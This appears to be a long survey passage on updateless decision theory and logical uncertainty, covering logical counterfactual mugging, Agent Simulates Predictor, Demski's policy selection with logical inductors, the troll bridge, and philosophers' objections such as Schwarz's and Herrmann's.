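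Another reader of the 2012 post gave a reason to treat proofs differently from coins. In UDT, an agent normally learns from an observation where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds. A proof can change the agent's beliefs about the collection itself, which can change the value of every policy. The reader didn't know how to balance the valuations from before and after the proof, but leaned towards refusing to pay.

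Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) makes the loss from paying more vivid by having the predictor return every week with the same offer, always based on the same coin toss. The sums are the same each time, so UDT keeps paying. After 100 weeks it has given up $10,000 for the sake of an outcome that never happened. Demski expects readers to feel even more uneasy if the predictor uses a digit of pi. But the unease already arises with the ordinary coin, so it is a stronger objection to paying in both cases than to treating them alike.

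The agent's policy has no effect on the digit, only on what the predictor pays if the digit is odd. In the number game and in Agent Simulates Predictor, the policy is supposed to affect the opponent's move, and therefore which proof the agent finds. Demski draws a related distinction in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. An agent that takes one box from Drescher's predictor gets the million itself, while an agent that pays the mugger loses $100 to benefit a possible self that it no longer believes in. One commenter thought the gain went to a different possible self in both cases. But in Drescher's problem, taking one box rules out the situation in which the agent finds the box empty, whereas the agent facing the mugger exists whether or not it pays.

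One can therefore refuse to pay the mugger when the coin is logical and still take one box. Demski mentions a proposal called asymptotic decision theory that handles Drescher's kind of problem without paying the mugger. The analogy with coins removes the objection that a proof can't be set aside because its conclusion could not have been otherwise, but it doesn't establish that an opponent's move depends on the agent's policy.

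### Keeping secrets

*Embedded Agency* describes a card game that doesn't involve a predictor that edits programs. Alice plays once and draws a low card, while Bob sits in the next room and can't see her face. She would save 25 cents by showing him the card. But a policy of hiding low cards saves her 75 cents whenever she draws a high one, because Bob then puts the probability of a high card at one half instead of 1.

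Bob isn't trying to punish her. He loses p² if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high. If he thinks the card is high with probability q, his expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p = q. He does best by stating what he believes.

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant finds the same pattern in poker and in ordinary social life. Someone with no secret may still refuse to answer a question, and accept a small social penalty, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do have a secret.

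The game works just as well with a logical fact. Suppose Alice's "card" is high if a distant digit of pi is odd, and she has time to compute the digit while Bob doesn't. Her losses are the same as before. Bob also doesn't have to reason about an impossible world, because as far as he knows the digit could be odd or even. The card game is therefore a better argument than the mugging for extending updatelessness to logic.

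However, Alice has a reason to hide the digit only while Bob cannot compute it. A proof about an opponent's move usually proves something the opponent already knows, as the human in the number game knows what number they wrote, so Alice's reason for hiding the digit does not carry over to such proofs. The card game also shows that a player can lose by making the best use of each fact when others can work out her habits, and this does apply to proofs about opponents.

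### Agents that would rewrite themselves

Garrabrant's problem with the 5 and the 10 shows that an agent can make this kind of mistake however much experience it has. The agent plays many rounds. In round n it takes A_n, which is 5 or 10, and it knows a bit b_n that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The predictor uses a much more powerful logical inductor, Q_n, but learns the bits much later. It does know what the agent would do if given either value. Apart from a constant scaling factor, the payoff is

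U_n = A_n + b_n · 100 · Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0)

where the last term is the predictor's probability that the agent takes the 5 when the bit is 0. With perfect predictions, the four possible policies have these payoffs.

| If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 | Payoff when 0 | Payoff when 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take 10 | take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| take 10 | take 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| take 5 | take 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
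| take 5 | take 10 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

Garrabrant's agent estimates the payoff of each action and takes the better one, but occasionally tries the other to keep learning about it. Taking the 10 yields 5 more than taking the 5 whichever bit the agent sees, so it learns to take the 10 in both cases and averages about 10. More experience can't correct this, because the 10 is the better action in every round for an agent that takes the bit as given.

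An agent that didn't know the bit would do much better. It would have to take the same amount in both cases, and it would learn that taking the 5 averages 55 and taking the 10 averages only 10. Learning the bit and updating on it therefore lowers the agent's average payoff by 45. If the agent learns the bit but follows the best policy, it averages 57.5, more than it could get without knowing the bit. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that information need not harm an updateless agent.

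Garrabrant was most concerned that an agent that wants to commit itself before it learns the bit would prefer to run on a different decision theory. Garrabrant regards this lack of reflective stability as a bad sign for any decision theory.

In Garrabrant's formal version, however, the bits are statements that the axioms of arithmetic neither prove nor refute, and their truth values are set at random. The agent is told the values and doesn't calculate them, so strictly speaking the bits behave more like coin tosses than digits of pi.

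*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* makes the argument with a fact that the agent can calculate. An AI has to write a program that will face the logical version of counterfactual mugging, and the AI gets the program's winnings. The AI can't compute the relevant digit of pi, but the program will be able to. All that matters about the program is whether it pays when asked, so writing it amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi will accept, so it will write a program that pays even when the answer is as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4.

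A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* concluded that reflective stability requires full updatelessness, and that other theories aren't worth studying because an AI wouldn't keep them for long. Demski replied that updatelessness might turn out to be incompatible with logical uncertainty, in which case one might have to settle for something less than full updatelessness.

Sophisticated choice is an older philosophical answer to inconsistent plans. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do later and makes only plans it will carry out. It refuses the mugger and never breaks a plan, so it is consistent over time. But if it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would turn itself into an agent that pays. It therefore lacks reflective stability, which is a stricter requirement than consistency over time. Someone who cares only about keeping to plans can reject that requirement.

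An agent that wants to rewrite itself doesn't necessarily have a bad decision theory. Demski notes that if a predictor threatened everything an agent cared about unless it became some other agent, the agent would comply whatever theory it used. The argument therefore has to be limited to fair problems. Demski and colleagues consider it fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it can choose to walk another way, but not for being written in C++.

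They use a condition of this kind to prove that UDT is stable when it chooses a whole policy at once. They assume that for any policy involving self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. If the world is fair, the two policies have the same expected payoff, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Seven months earlier, Demski had written that he knew of no such theorem.

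The proof is simple because the agent chooses everything it will ever do in one calculation, and Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying for that reason. Dai's first version of UDT, which chooses one response at a time, needs stronger assumptions. Suppose an agent must press a button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other press will be green with probability q, green is worth 10q dollars and red is worth 5(1 − q). If q is below one third, it will press red, and it would do better to rewrite itself as an agent that chooses both presses together.

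It is so far only a conjecture that some version of UDT would be stable for agents that are uncertain about logic. Nobody yet knows how to specify such an agent, because its earliest beliefs may be too poor to guide its choice of policy. Demski suspects that an agent with a very broad prior would rewrite itself because of its ignorance (*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*).

Of the three arguments, the one from reflective stability applies most directly to proofs about opponents. Suppose an agent expects to meet Drescher's predictor but has not yet simulated it. The agent will get $1,000 if it uses the simulation in the usual way, and $1,000,000 if it binds itself to take one box and the predictor can tell. It would choose to bind itself, just as an agent about to play the number game would want to rule out writing 1 in reply to 9. When both players can bind themselves, each has a reason to commit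 before the other, which can lead to a commitment race.

The argument assumes that the agent had an earlier self that had not yet found the proof and whose commitment could still influence the opponent. An agent that has had the proof since it started running has no such earlier self. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* suggests that such an agent should take its starting probabilities from its creators, who lacked the computing power to find the proof.

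## The case for a short period of reasoning before choosing a policy

An agent that wants to choose its policy before using a proof needs beliefs that don't yet include the proof. A logical inductor has no prior to go back to, but the agent can use the inductor's earlier states instead. For example, after a million steps of computation, the agent can look up the probabilities its inductor gave after the first thousand and choose a policy with those.

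Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* makes this into an algorithm. The agent faces a long series of decision problems, and in problem n it has time to run the inductor for n steps. A function f that grows much more slowly than n, such as log n, fixes when the agent chooses its policy. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the inductor for f(n) steps.
2. It goes through a list of programs, each of which is a possible policy, and uses the inductor's early probabilities to estimate the payoff of adopting each one.
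3. It adopts the program with the highest estimate, except that it occasionally picks a program at random.
4. It runs the inductor on to step n, gives the later probabilities to the program it adopted, and does what the program outputs.

The programs can be very simple, because most of the computation happens in the longer run. One program compares the expected payoffs of the actions at step n and takes the best, as an updating agent would. Another might look up the probability that an opponent will cooperate and respond to that. So the agent can still choose to update, if updating looks best after the short period of reasoning.

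In symbols, let m = f(n). The estimate for a program p is

E_m( U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p )

where E_m is the expected value according to the inductor after m steps, U(x) is the payoff in problem x, and policy(x) is the program the agent adopts there. The formula has an unknown x in place of n because, after only m steps, the inductor may have no sensible beliefs about statements that contain a number as large as n. The agent therefore asks how p would do in a problem with the same early stage as this one. If f is the base-2 logarithm rounded down, m = 10 covers every problem from 1,024 to 2,047. Demski expects this vagueness to do little harm, since the adopted program can take the true n into account.

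The random picks let policy selection avoid a mistake that *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes. An agent can take $5 or $10, with no predictor involved. A trader with most of the market's money bets that the agent would do worse by taking the $10. The agent believes the market and takes the $5, which cancels the bet, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet next time. If the agent sometimes takes the $10 at random, the trader loses money and the agent learns that the $10 is better.

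The list of programs has to grow, or it might never include the best one. But if it grows too fast, a program may rank first only because its estimate is too high. Demski proposes growing the list slowly enough that traders can spot overrated programs and bet against them. He thinks some rate of growth would work but didn't calculate it.

### Why the early ignorance helps

Once the agent in Agent Simulates Predictor has finished its long run, it knows the prediction, and taking both boxes looks $1,000 better.

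After f(n) steps, the inductor has not yet computed the prediction, but it has learned from easier problems of the same kind, in which the box was mostly full for programs that took only that box. It might put the chance of a full box at 90 percent if the agent adopts such a program and 10 percent if it adopts one that takes both. The expected payoffs are then $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. The agent can detect a link between its policy and the prediction only while it is uncertain about the prediction.

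The timing of the random picks also matters. Garrabrant considered an agent that experiments with single actions at the last moment, facing a predictor that uses the same inductor and so can't tell when the agent will experiment. The predictor rewards the agent if it predicts a certain action. When the agent tries that action as an experiment, the prediction doesn't change, so the agent learns that its action makes no difference. In policy selection, the agent instead experiments with whole programs and picks them early. The picks look random to the inductor at step f(n), but a predictor that computes for longer can work out which program the agent picked and respond to it, so an agent that tries one-boxing will find a full box.

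Demski takes this as a partial answer to an old puzzle about what "if the agent had acted differently" means. Someone outside a decision problem can put a different agent into it and see what happens. The agent inside can't do that, but it recovers most of the outsider's view by going back to an early state. Each amount of computation gives a slightly different view, and Demski holds that none of them is the correct one.

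### Coins, predictors and a blackmailer

Demski's results describe what the agent will eventually do as n grows, and most of them require f(n) to stay below some limit.

With a logical coin, the agent learns to pay the mugger as long as the coin is too hard for the inductor to settle by step f(n). If settling the coin in problem n takes about √n steps, then f(n) = log n grows slowly enough. At n = 1,000,000, the agent chooses its policy after about 20 steps, while settling the coin would take about 1,000. If the coin takes only ten steps to settle, the agent already knows the result when it chooses, and it refuses to pay. With a slower f, the agent would also pay when the coin is easier to settle, but it would choose its policies with cruder beliefs. Demski thinks this is a real trade-off, because an agent that pays even when the coin is easy to settle has to take "crazier possibilities"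 seriously.

Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the start and decide at once how to handle them. Demski replied that an inductor's first beliefs are too poor for it to recognise a mugging. Armstrong also suggested a rule of ignoring the coin. Demski accepted that as a special case but doubted that the only options for every fact are to ignore it or update on it, since policy selection can respond to a fact in other ways.

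For Agent Simulates Predictor, Demski gives the predictor its own inductor, which runs for g(n) steps, fewer than the agent's n. The versions with PA and ZFC depended on which side had the stronger axioms as well as which had more computing power. The difference in axioms matters less with inductors, because an inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust the results of stronger proof systems. The agent learns to take one box if f(n) is well below g(n), so that the predictor has time to work out which policy the agent chose.

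Its exact policy depends on how the predictor fills the box:

- If the predictor puts in $1,000,000 whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95 percent, the agent can take one box just over 95 percent of the time. It then gets about $1,000,000 + 0.05 × $1,000 = $1,000,050 on average, $50 more than if it always took one box.
- If the predictor puts in $1,000,000 multiplied by that probability, each extra percentage point of one-boxing adds $10,000 to the box and costs the agent $10 from the other one. The best policy is to take one box every time.

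In another problem, the agent's creator wants flowers planted and will run the agent only if it will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant them, but prefers planting them to never existing. An agent that uses policy selection plants the flowers if it doesn't yet know at step f(n) whether it exists. It may be impossible to choose a policy that early, since an agent with built-in axioms about itself, or with sensory input, could infer that it exists before it has chosen anything. No choice of f helps if the inductor starts out with the fact that the agent exists.

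In XOR blackmail, an honest predictor knows whether a rare disaster has struck the agent's house. It sends a letter asking for money if and only if either the disaster has happened or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Suppose the disaster has a 1 percent chance and costs $1,000,000, and the letter asks for $1,000. To an agent that has the letter, paying would be good news, because it would mean the house is fine. But an agent that pays gets the letter whenever there is no disaster, which costs it 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 on average, and it loses its house just as often as an agent that refuses.

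Demski models this with a simulated copy of the agent that receives the letter whether or not the predictor really sends it. Policy selection learns to refuse, since the probability of disaster is the same under every policy. Demski states no limit on f in this case, but the agent must choose its policy before the letter arrives. If the inductor already had the letter at step f(n), a policy of paying would again look like evidence that the house is fine.

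### Two agents of the same kind

Demski is less sure about the prisoner's dilemma, where both players may use policy selection. He suggests they might settle on a program called NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it assigns to the other player cooperating.

If two players simply match each other's probability of cooperating, they can get stuck at any level, including 0, because each correctly predicts the other. They avoid this if both add one percentage point. If one cooperates 40 percent of the time, the other cooperates 41 percent of the time, so the first should cooperate 42 percent of the time, not 40. The probabilities are consistent only when both players always cooperate.

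NicerBot isn't the best reply to itself, however. With the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma above (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator), a player who cooperates with probability a against an opponent who cooperates with probability b gets

1 + 2b − a

on average. Against a NicerBot that adds one point, always cooperating gives 2. Cooperating 99 percent of the time gives 1 + 2 − 0.99 = 2.01, because the NicerBot still cooperates every time. At 98 percent the NicerBot starts to cooperate less, and the average falls back to 2. So each player has a small reason to hold back, and Demski guesses that play would hover close to full cooperation.

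He gives no condition on f here, but he expects the outcome to change a lot if the players use different choices of f. In the other problems, the predictor responds to the agent without choosing a policy of its own. Here each player wants to choose early enough for the other to respond to its choice, and the results for a single agent don't show how that would end.

### The troll bridge

Policy selection fails on a problem that came mainly from the researcher Sam Eisenstat. An agent can stay put, for a payoff of 5, or cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10 if it crosses safely. A troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of 0, if the agent crosses because it chose at random, but does nothing if the agent crosses because crossing looked best.

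An agent that starts out pessimistic crosses only on random picks, and the bridge blows up each time, so its pessimism seems justified. In Demski's proof sketch, even an optimistic agent eventually stops crossing and collecting its 10. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0", and let □C mean that the inductor has a proof of C by step f(n).

1. Suppose □C is true, and suppose the agent crosses.
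2. The agent crosses either because of a random pick or because crossing looked best.
3. Crossing can't have looked best. The inductor has a proof that crossing gives 0, and staying gives 5. Once n is large enough, its probabilities are consistent enough to reflect this.
4. So the agent crossed because of a random pick, the troll blew up the bridge, and the agent got 0.
5. Therefore, if □C is true, C is true. In symbols, □C → C.
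6. The agent's own proof system can go through these steps, so it proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem, it then proves C.
7. When the inductor finds this proof, the early estimate for crossing drops to 0. From then on, the agent stays put except on random picks.

The proof does not show that the bridge is dangerous to an agent that crosses because crossing looks best. C becomes true because the agent believes it and so never crosses on purpose. The agent then crosses only when it picks at random, and in those cases it does get 0. If random picks are rare, it averages about 5 when it could have averaged nearly 10.

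A slower f delays this but can't prevent it. In the coin and predictor problems, the fact that the agent should not know too early can get harder to compute as n grows, so f(n) can always be too small to compute it. But the argument about the bridge is a single general proof that covers all large n, so the early inductor will eventually run long enough to find it as long as f keeps growing. If f stopped growing, the agent might never find the proof, but its early beliefs would also never improve.

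Agents that search for proofs also refuse to cross in a version where the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Their refusal is understandable, because they can't prove that PA is consistent. An agent that weighs probabilities should accept a tiny risk, but a similar proof stops it from crossing, even if crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0 and the explosion is worth minus a millionth. But an agent that learns from experience without reasoning about proofs can keep crossing if it starts out confident enough.

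The troll is arguably unfair, since it rewards the agent based on why it crosses and not just whether it does. But it does not punish any agent that crosses for the ordinary reason. On most rounds the agent loses 5 because of its own proof, and no opponent is exploiting it.

Demski had not checked the proof in detail. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, doubted it and advised care with the words "sufficiently large" and with Löb's theorem. He proposed testing it on a market in which a trader with 90 percent of the initial money strongly favours crossing. Demski answered that if the inductor gives probability 1 to a statement as soon as it is proved, that trader loses its money once the proof appears. He said the argument might fail if the inductor comes to believe proved statements quickly but not immediately, though he would be surprised if the result were very different.

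### Other ways of deciding early

Wei Dai had a similar idea several years earlier. His original theory, UDT 1.0 (McAllister calls it UDT1), picks one output at a time, while the amended version, UDT 1.1, picks a whole policy at once. In a note of January 2011, later posted as *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, Dai described a prisoner's dilemma that causes trouble for both. Player A has to decide within 10^100 steps of computation. Player B has 3^^^3 steps, which is a power tower of more than seven trillion threes. While B is working out the consequences of its options, it is likely to simulate A and so prove what A does. B then defects, since A's move looks fixed. Dai called this "unintentional simulation", because B never set out to learn A's move and would have done better without using it.

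UDT 2, Dai's proposed remedy, differs from UDT 1.1 in two ways: its policies are programs instead of tables of inputs and outputs, and it decides as it goes along how long to think before choosing one. When Christiano asked what policy selection added, Demski said he knew of no problem it solves that UDT 2 shouldn't also solve. Policy selection's advantage is its exact definition, in which f sets how updateless the agent is.

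In practice the two methods may not differ much, because a policy-selection agent can adopt a program that reasons for longer and chooses a policy later. Both methods need early beliefs that are good enough to show when it is too soon to decide. Neither can count on having them, because logical inductors guarantee almost nothing about how good their beliefs are after a short run.

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, which Demski posted in May 2017, avoids choosing a stopping time by averaging over many problems. The agent has a finite list of strategies. In each round, it calculates the average payoff each strategy would have earned on all the problems so far, and it switches only if another strategy beats its current one by more than a set margin. If each strategy's average settles down and the effects of early mistakes wear off, the agent will eventually stop switching, and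 its average payoff will end up within that margin of the best available.

This agent pays the mugger if the coins are successive digits of pi, because a policy of paying wins $10,000 about half the time and loses $100 the rest. But if the series includes only the problems in which the digit is even, paying loses $100 every time, so the agent refuses, even though the offer is the same. Demski compares the choice of series to the choice of a prior and suggests preferring the broader series when in doubt. Another weakness is that the method assumes there is a correct way to say what another strategy would have earned. The agent also ignores the consequences of any early decision that matters forever.

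Demski later saw it as an advantage of policy selection that it doesn't need to place a problem in an arbitrary series. That seems only partly right, because a policy-selection agent also learns from a series of problems. If that series had only even digits, the early inductor would learn that the prize never comes.

Alex Mennen tried to solve Agent Simulates Predictor with an agent that commits to an action early and can go on computing afterwards. The predictor simulates the agent up to the point where the agent commits to taking one box. The predictor can then prove that the agent will take one box, whatever the agent works out later.

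One critic asked what would happen if the rules required the agent to print a full simulation of the predictor before choosing, or get nothing. Mennen replied that the agent could still commit first and print the simulation afterwards, although the algorithm would need changes to let it choose its output in pieces. In the critic's harder variant, the agent needs the completed simulation as a key to decrypt the rules of the game. Mennen had no good answer at first, but later suggested that the agent could use what it had computed about the predictor only to read the rules. The harder variant shows a limit of any method that depends on stopping early, including policy selection, because the agent can't choose sensibly before it knows what game it is playing.

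Deciding early is also harder for an agent that relies entirely on proofs. It would have to prove that it is still early enough for the predictor to verify its choice, and that the predictor will make no false predictions in the time it has. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes it very unlikely that the agent can prove both at once. A logical inductor can come to trust the predictor without proving that it is reliable, so it has a better chance of finding a suitable moment to decide.

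In *Being legible to other agents by committing to using weaker reasoning systems*, Mennen suggests solving the problem from the other side. If one agent wants another to be able to rely on its conclusions, it can restrict itself to a weaker set of axioms that the other can prove sound. It has to do this quickly enough for the other agent to simulate the decision. In Agent Simulates Predictor, Mennen has the predictor restrict itself:

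1. The predictor commits to axioms that the agent trusts.
2. It simulates the agent and predicts that the agent will do what it did in the simulation. This takes very little logic, so weak axioms are enough.
3. The agent simulates the predictor only as far as its commitment, concludes that the prediction will be right, and takes one box.

This works only if the predictor wants the agent to take one box, and the problem usually doesn't specify the predictor's motives. The human in the number game has no such wish, because the human profits from the agent's habit of replying to a fixed number. Mennen thinks the agent's position is somewhat unfair if the predictor is sound but the agent underestimates the probability of this, since the agent then has to do well with false beliefs. A reader who welcomed the idea asked how an agent could know when to restrict itself, and whether it could easily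 tell that a more limited reasoner existed.

### A "dirty hack"

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty hack", though one that solves more problems at once than any other he knows of. His main complaint is that everything depends on f, and the theory doesn't specify how to choose it. The agent has to choose its policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns the fact it should set aside, and Demski has no principled way to find that moment.

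The results also hold only in the limit, and convergence is very slow if f grows slowly. With f(n) = log₂ n, an agent can run its inductor for 1,000 steps before choosing a policy only if the full run takes 2^1000 steps, a number with 302 digits. *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant, Critch and colleagues, describes logical inductors as "not intended for practical use", so this doesn't count against policy selection as theory. But the result that "the agent learns to take one box" is almost no evidence of how an agent of realistic size would behave.

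Demski is also dissatisfied with what the method shows about reflective stability. He expects that a chosen program would rarely have reason to replace itself with another that runs about as fast, because it could look up what the other program would do and do the same. But the agent is then locked into a program it chose after very little thought. He would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without conflicting with its earlier choices, and he doubts that policy selection can provide one.

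Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, later suggested adding a stage in which the agent runs the inductor for f(f(n)) steps and uses those beliefs to decide how the inductor at step f(n) should choose the policy. Demski replied that it would be better to respect human intuitions about which facts to set aside. An agent may hand control to beings we don't think exist if it sets aside too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it sets aside too little.

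Martín Soto, who had tried something similar with colleagues, agreed that extra stages can help in particular cases. They better protect the agent against facts it would do better not to act on, but they also leave the first decision to an even less informed inductor. In the example with 2^1000 steps, the inductor would make that decision after about ten steps. The agent would still need to know how fast f should grow, and Soto argues that nobody can determine this in general without already knowing which facts the agent should update on.

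## The case for using every proof the agent has

If nobody can work out in advance which facts an agent should ignore, one option is to have it ignore none. An agent that uses every proof it finds needs no stopping time and no record of its earlier beliefs, and it never turns down money it has proved it can have. But it earns only $1,000 in Agent Simulates Predictor and $1 in the number game. People who favour such an agent either deny that these results count against it or accept them for the sake of a simpler theory.

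Supporters of using every proof disagree about whether the agent should also update on its observations. Some would have it update on everything it learns, so it refuses to pay Nesov's mugger whether the mugger uses a real coin or a digit of pi. Others would have it update on whatever it works out but not on what it observes, so it pays if the mugger uses a real coin but refuses if he uses a digit of pi.

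### Free information

The general argument for using what one knows is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good made famous in 1967, as the philosopher Kevin Dorst recalls in *Evidence*. According to the theorem, free information never lowers an agent's expected utility if the agent then chooses the best action given what it has learned.

In one number game, the human can write only 3 or 7 and decides by tossing a coin. An agent that doesn't know the result does best to write 7, which earns $7 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of $3.50, while writing 3 always earns $3. An agent that learns the number writes 7 against 3 and 3 against 7, and averages $5. Even a tip that is right only 80 percent of the time raises the average from $3.50 to $4.30, because the agent can write 7 on a tip of 3, for an average of $5.60, and 3 on a tip of 7, for a sure $3.

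In symbols, let s be the state of the world, e the information and u(a, s) the payoff of action a. Then

Σ_e P(e) · max_a Σ_s P(s | e) · u(a, s) ≥ max_a Σ_s P(s) · u(a, s)

The right-hand side is the average payoff of the best action chosen without the information. An agent with the information could take that same action whatever it learned and get the same average payoff. Choosing the best action after each e gives an average payoff at least as high.

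The two sides use the same P(s), an assumption that fails when somebody picks s by working out how the agent will use e. Suppose the human stops using the coin and knows that the agent will see the number and make its best reply. The human now writes 7 every time, and the agent gets $3, less than it averaged by guessing. The agent's information is still accurate and free, but the human's choice depends on the agent having it.

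Good's conclusion still holds for an updateless agent as long as nobody punishes it merely for knowing something, because its policy can always ignore what it learns. In this game, the agent could look at the number and write 7 regardless. A human who knew that would write 3, and the agent would get $7.

Dorst calls it a platitude that evidence "makes your beliefs more accurate and your decisions more wise". Here only the claim about accuracy holds. On the account in *Local Trust*, one fully trusts another's judgement on a question exactly when one expects their estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own. By that standard, the agent should fully trust its later self, which has the proof, about what the human will write, but it may still not want that later self to choose the reply.

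Good's theorem also supports learning by calculation less strongly than learning by observation. It assumes that the agent's current probabilities equal its expectation of its later ones, and a logical inductor's probabilities need not meet this condition at any finite stage.

### Good dispositions and good acts

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that a good disposition can lead to a bad act. He is criticizing functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares developed and which is closely related to UDT. An FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision theory recommended one action or another.

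Schwarz considers a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Whichever someone sees in the second box, they get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking only the second, yet most people disposed to take one box leave with a million. An agent that has proved what Drescher's predictor predicted is in much the same position, because it knows what is in the box before it chooses.

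Schwarz accepts that being disposed to take one box can be advantageous, but denies that this makes one-boxing the right choice for someone who can already see the contents. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and who will never face such a demand again. FDT recommends refusing, since people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

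The example is weaker against updateless agents than it looks. Suppose ruin costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer, who demands $1, approaches everyone who would pay. A policy of paying then costs $1. A policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 times the chance that the blackmailer approaches a refuser by mistake, so refusing is better only if that chance is below one in a million. Schwarz's blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and with an error rate of one in a thousand, an updateless agent would pay too. There is a real disagreement when the blackmailer demands more. If he wants $100,000, refusing is the better policy whenever the error rate is below 10 percent.

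Supporters of FDT point out that its followers end up richer in such problems. Schwarz answers that this depends on how one measures success. Among people already being blackmailed, those who pay do better, but refusers may do better over a lifetime because they face fewer demands. An engineer designing an agent would care about the lifetime result. Even then, the best design depends on the environment, since somebody might reward agents for *not* using FDT.

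Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* gives an example called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as in the original problem, but the demon puts the million in the opaque box only if the agent would have taken both boxes in the original. Everyone should take both boxes in the new problem. Doing so gets $1,000 for an agent disposed to take one box in the original and $1,001,000 for an agent disposed to take both. Schwarz sees no reason to call this less fair than Newcomb's problem.

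An updateless agent can answer by choosing one policy for both problems. Let w be the probability that it will face the original and 1 − w the probability that it will face the Revenge. Being disposed to take one box in the original has the higher expected payoff if

w · $1,000,000 + (1 − w) · $1,000 > w · $1,000 + (1 − w) · $1,001,000

which holds when w is above about 0.50025. So the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem only if it thinks the original at least slightly more likely than the Revenge. A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that it is far more likely in ordinary life, where people often offer trust to those they judge trustworthy and hardly ever punish them for it. That seems right about people. But the updateless agent does need an opinion about which predictors it might meet, and an agent that updates can act without one.

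Schwarz also suggests making agents resist blackmail by changing what they want. Someone proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to paying will refuse, and refusing is their best choice given what they want. This also works in the number game. Suppose an agent considers every dollar by which the human beats it as bad as losing $3. If the human writes 9, replying with 1 is worth 1 − 3 × 8 = −23 to this agent. If the human writes 6, replying with 4 is worth 4 − 3 × 2 = −2. In both cases, the agent prefers to leave both of them with nothing. A human who knows this writes 5, and the agent gets $5 while updating on every proof it has.

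Changing the agent's values doesn't help with every problem. Schwarz says his preferred agent, which uses causal decision theory and cares about others, would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but he expects such situations to almost never arise. And an agent that wanted only money would have a reason to give itself this pride before playing, so it would still lack reflective stability.

### Plans and their execution

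Philosophers have met the same conflict in problems where one agent makes several choices over time. Steele, in *Dynamic Decision Theory*, describes sophisticated choice as the orthodox approach. It works by backward induction, which means settling the last choice first. Before it simulates Drescher's predictor, a sophisticated agent would reason as follows:

1. After the simulation I will know what is in the opaque box, and I will take both boxes because that gives $1,000 more.
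2. I therefore can't count on carrying out a plan to simulate the predictor and then take one box.
3. The predictor can work this out too, so I should expect $1,000.

A resolute agent gives weight to the past as well as the future. If it planned to take one box, it carries out the plan even after the simulation. An updateless agent also follows plans that it never made but would have made if it had considered the matter earlier.

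Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* calls a plan "rationally choosable" if it would be rational to settle on it in advance, given certainty of following it, and "rationally implementable" if every step is a rational choice when the time comes. For an agent that updates, taking one box from Drescher's predictor can be choosable without being implementable. Schwarz found that an attractive form of causal decision theory allows such plans even in short sequences of choices where the agent learns nothing relevant along the way, so proofs about opponents are not the only source of the gap. Someone who updates can accept the gap by separating dispositions from acts, as Schwarz does, while the updateless side sees it as the defect that needs fixing.

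According to the argument from reflective stability, any wish an agent has to rewrite itself is a warning sign. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* questions how consistent rational agents should be, because at the extremes consistency can conflict with learning. An agent can guarantee that it never departs from its original policy by choosing every future response now, using its present beliefs. If those beliefs are bad, the agent is stuck with the consequences. Defenders can reply that a good policy leaves plenty of room to learn, as Dai's did with the urn. However, the policy allows only the kinds of learning that the early beliefs recommend.

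### Leaving out what the agent knows to be false

Another reason to update comes from work on how agents should represent the world. Herrmann's *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (2023) sets two conditions for a model in which an agent sees itself as part of nature. The richness condition requires the model to include all the agent's reasoning, including reasoning about itself. The austerity condition requires the model to leave out anything the agent is certain is false.

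*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a later post by Herrmann and co-authors, uses these conditions to compare two standard frameworks. Leonard Savage's framework requires the agent to rank every function from states of the world to outcomes, including "if it rains there is a nuclear war, and if it doesn't, aliens attack". Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's framework includes only propositions the agent considers possible.

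If an agent has proved that the opaque box is empty, austerity excludes the full box from its model, so the agent cannot consider how a policy would do if the box were full. It can only compare getting $1,000 by taking both boxes with getting nothing by taking just the opaque one. Herrmann presents austerity as a condition on models of agents, so applying it to the dispute over proofs is a further step. His dissertation also concerns ideally rational agents and sets aside limits on computation. Such agents are logically omniscient, so they are never uncertain about something they could later prove.

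Updateless agents can also satisfy austerity. An updateless agent judges its policies using beliefs that still allow for a full box, so the full box belongs in the model it uses to judge them. Austerity doesn't settle whether the agent should choose using its current model or one that was appropriate earlier.

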